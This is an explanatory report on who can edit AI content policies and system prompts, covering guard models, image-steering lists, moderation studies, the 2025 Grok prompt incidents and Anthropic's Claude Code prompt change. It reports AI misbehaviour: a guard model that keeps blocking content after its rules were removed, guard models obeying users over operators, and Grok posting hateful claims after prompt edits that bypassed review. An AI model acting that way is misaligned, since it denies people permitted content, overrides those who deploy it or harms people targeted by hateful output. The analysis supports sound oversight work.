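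If a forum for horror writers changes its policy to allow graphic descriptions of injuries, but the developer's instructions prohibit them, the model may keep flagging the stories. The moderators can read and change their own policy, but they may not be able to see the instruction that overrides it. Although the program accepts whatever they type, they have only part of the right to edit the boundary.

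Training can also make an edit fail, even without a higher instruction. DynaGuard, for example, kept blocking most items after researchers deleted the rules against them. The moderators may be unable to tell whether training or a higher instruction caused an edit to fail.

The hierarchy can also fail in the other direction. OpenAI's guard models sometimes followed user instructions that contradicted the operator's, so a rule at the top of the hierarchy does not guarantee a minimum level of protection.

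Safe Latent Diffusion has no hierarchy at all, but a hosted image service could build one by giving different people control over different items. For example:

| Item | Who could remove it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "child abuse" | Only the developer | No deploying company or user needs to remove it |
| "nudity" | The deploying company or an adult user | An artist may want to draw nudes |
| "skyscrapers" | The user who added it | Yoon and colleagues mention people whom such pictures distress |

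Joining the items into one string would not work well because removing "nudity" or adding "skyscrapers" would also change how the program steers away from "child abuse". A long list of personal additions could also push the fixed items past the text encoder's limit.

The service could give the fixed items their own noise estimate, which would add a fourth estimate to each step, or enforce them with a separate checker. Either way, a user would need to see several lists to know what the system suppresses.

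### When policy writers and engineers do the same job

On content platforms, policy specialists traditionally wrote the rules and engineers built the classifiers that enforced them. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, describe how these jobs merge when the policy itself becomes the model's instruction. Policy specialists now need to know how different phrasing changes a model's output. Engineers who reword a prompt to improve accuracy are changing how the platform enforces its policy, perhaps without any training in law or ethics.

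A very small edit to the text can change a model's verdicts. Palla and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, to sort 2,115 requests for music playlists into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". Moderators at a large music platform had already labelled the requests. One version of the policy changed only the punctuation and another shortened the phrasing. The model's average accuracy over five runs was almost identical with the two versions, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but its verdicts on some requests differed. An engineer who checked only the average would miss those differences.

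It is difficult to decide which edits need formal documentation. Palla and colleagues worry that documenting every minor change would be too much work, but that documenting too few changes would leave nobody able to explain how enforcement had changed. They propose a "prompt genealogy", a version history that records each change and the reason for it.

Documenting edits may be manageable if software saves every version automatically. The editors could then write a full explanation only for edits that change a verdict in a fixed set of test cases.

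Even a complete edit history would not settle who was at fault for a wrong verdict, because the error can come from the wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. If the policy specialist and the engineer both edited the text, each can plausibly blame the other or the model.

Palla and colleagues also fear that platforms will choose rules because models can apply them easily. Suppose the video-game forum wants to ban accusations made in bad faith. The model can recognise an accusation far more reliably than a motive, so the forum may ban all accusations instead. They compare this with the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines made local stations more alike. They present this effect as a risk and don't measure how often it happens.

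### Volunteer communities

An editable policy may not be enough for volunteer communities, even though they often write their own rules. Neumann, Turk and colleagues argue that writing the rules is only part of how these communities govern themselves. Moderators also apply the rules using what they know about the members, discuss difficult cases with one another, and revise the rules as norms change.

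In the game forum, a moderator might know that the person accusing Rook77 of cheating is a friend making a joke. After several such cases, the moderators might decide that the rule needs an exception. If a model judges every post, the moderators may never notice the problem. They also get less practice judging posts, which makes it harder for them to correct the model.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that prompts alone can't provide "meaningful community governance". They say a model should only assist or supplement human decisions, because it can't take responsibility for its own. They also say members should be able to contest the model's decisions.

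The paper relies on earlier research and does not study a community that has adopted such a model, so the loss of expertise is a prediction. Volunteers could instead gain expertise if the model handled obvious spam and left them more time for difficult posts. To keep the moderators involved, the forum could send them every appeal and a random sample of the model's decisions.

### The edits to Grok in 2025

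The 2025 edits to Grok's system prompt show what can happen when a company controls editing access poorly. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it answers posts on Musk's social network X. Its system prompt affects its tone, opinions and use of sources as well as what it refuses. xAI (2026) lists system prompts in its safety framework as a safeguard for enforcing its "basic refusal policy".

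In February 2025, X users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). He said the employee had worked at OpenAI and that Musk wasn't involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, but it is unclear how long it had been active.

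The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using another control, such as further training. This is unproven, but if it is true, people who could read and edit the prompt lacked control over part of Grok's behaviour.

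The next incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone changed the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?", Grok answered with a discussion of attacks on white farmers (Associated Press in Newsday, 2025).

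xAI fixed the problem the same day and published an explanation late the next day. It called the edit unauthorised and said that someone had circumvented the existing review process. VentureBeat, which printed the full statement, notes that xAI did not name the person or reveal exactly what had changed. The company promised to:

- publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and accept public feedback on every change
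- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review
- set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock

The edit may have affected other subjects too. On May 15, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggested that the altered prompt might have encouraged general distrust of mainstream accounts, but xAI had not confirmed a connection.

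In July, the public could read a new instruction before the worst results appeared. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated the published prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. News outlets covered the edit on July 7. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the disputed instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

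Later that week, xAI gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement, which said that a software update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt, where they remained active for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran experiments to find the lines responsible and blamed three. One encouraged Grok to offend people who were "politically correct", another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts instead of refusing.

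This explanation doesn't show how much the new instruction contributed. The old and new instructions overlapped in time and both encouraged politically incorrect answers, and xAI's statement included no results for individual lines. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If both are right, an editor should expect some small edits to have large, hard-to-predict effects.

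The monitoring xAI promised in May did not stop the July posts quickly. xAI said its staff noticed the problem on the morning of July 8. The 16-hour period ended at about 3 p.m., so Grok kept answering for at least three hours after they noticed.

A week later, xAI edited the prompt to fix a fault in Grok 4, its newest model, and published the details. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model sometimes answered "What do you think?" by searching for the views of Musk or xAI. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that such a change can alter a system's behaviour quickly without a full update. Any restriction on editing also slows down repairs like this one.

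The promised review was meant to stop employees from acting alone. It doesn't protect against an edit that the company itself wants, and xAI published the "politically incorrect" instruction as part of its official prompt. After the May incident, the investor Paul Graham had warned against widely used AI systems being "editorialized on the fly" by the people who control them. Preventing that would require a limit that the company's management can't remove, or an outside body with the power to object.

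### Edits and omissions since then

An authorised and tested edit can still do harm, as one did at Anthropic in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, on April 16. The line limited the length of the model's messages and did not concern prohibited content. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop on two models. The company removed the line on April 20.

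Two other recent product changes made the cause harder to find because each affected different users at different times. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every model for each prompt edit, and to remove lines one at a time to measure their effects. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for edits that might make the model less capable.

Leaving the text unedited can also cause harm. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined Grok's published safety rules, which take priority over its other instructions. The rules prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material, but they also directed Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The rules had not changed for two months. The wording alone can't show how often Grok produced illegal images, but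 it was a reason for someone with the right to edit the rules to review them.

xAI's framework, which took effect in June 2026, assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for serious incidents. It gives four examples of events that may trigger a new evaluation, including an updated model and a serious incident. None of them specifically mentions an edited prompt, although one covers any material change in the company's reasons for accepting a risk.

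### Controls and what they cost

Editable text is attractive mainly because it is quick to change, and most controls on editing slow it down to some degree. Neumann, Turk and colleagues make a similar point about moderation prompts, where typing a new rule takes moments but a community still has to agree on the wording, evaluate it and try it out.

Naming an owner for each layer of the text takes little effort. The owner approves changes and must revisit the wording when complaints arrive. An urgent edit may have to wait until the owner is available, so a busy service also needs a deputy on call.

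Review by a second person would probably have stopped the February edit to Grok, which the employee made without asking anyone. The software has to enforce the review, because in May someone got around xAI's existing process. The review should also cover the code that assembles the prompt. In July, by xAI's account, a software update brought back the old instructions, so a reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt could have missed them. A program could compare the text that reaches the model with the approved version and raise an alarm if they differ. This check takes a fraction of a second, while a human review may take minutes to days.

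A version history adds almost no delay and makes it easier to undo a bad edit. But the program should restore only the last approved version, because an older one may contain instructions that the company withdrew for good reason.

Testing an edit takes longer than making it, often because people have to label the test cases. A guard model that needs a tenth of a second per verdict can run 300 cases in about 30 seconds, while one that reasons for 13 seconds per verdict takes just over an hour. If a person needs one minute to decide the correct verdict for each case, preparing the set takes five hours. Most of those cases can be reused after the next edit.

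Image generators are slower to test. Yoon and colleagues measured roughly 10 seconds per image for Safe Latent Diffusion. At that speed, the full I2P benchmark would take more than five days on one graphics processor. A service would need many processors or a smaller set of prompts to test routine edits.

Limits that editors at lower layers cannot remove protect against careless or malicious changes by those editors, but they also delay legitimate exceptions. If a developer prohibits all nudity, a medical school has to wait for the developer to allow anatomical drawings. The fixed layer should therefore be short and prohibit only content that no deployment needs.

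Appeals don't delay an edit, but they take staff time afterwards. If a platform's model made as many false alarms as the best model in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky test, the platform could receive many justified appeals. Image steering makes appeals even harder, because users may not know there is anything to appeal.

A service can keep some of the speed by setting different rules for restoring old wording and adding new wording. One person on call could restore the last approved version, or switch the system off, without waiting for anyone. New wording would need review and tests. In an emergency, the owner could add a prohibition before review, but it would expire after two days unless a reviewer approved it. It might block some harmless content before then.

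These internal controls still leave the company's management free to approve any edit. A service could publish planned edits several days in advance and let an outside panel delay them. In July 2025, journalists noticed Grok's new instruction before the antisemitic posts began, but they had no formal way to block the instruction. Advance notice would slow ordinary edits and could help people exploit a gap before the service closed it, so urgent prohibitions would need an exemption.
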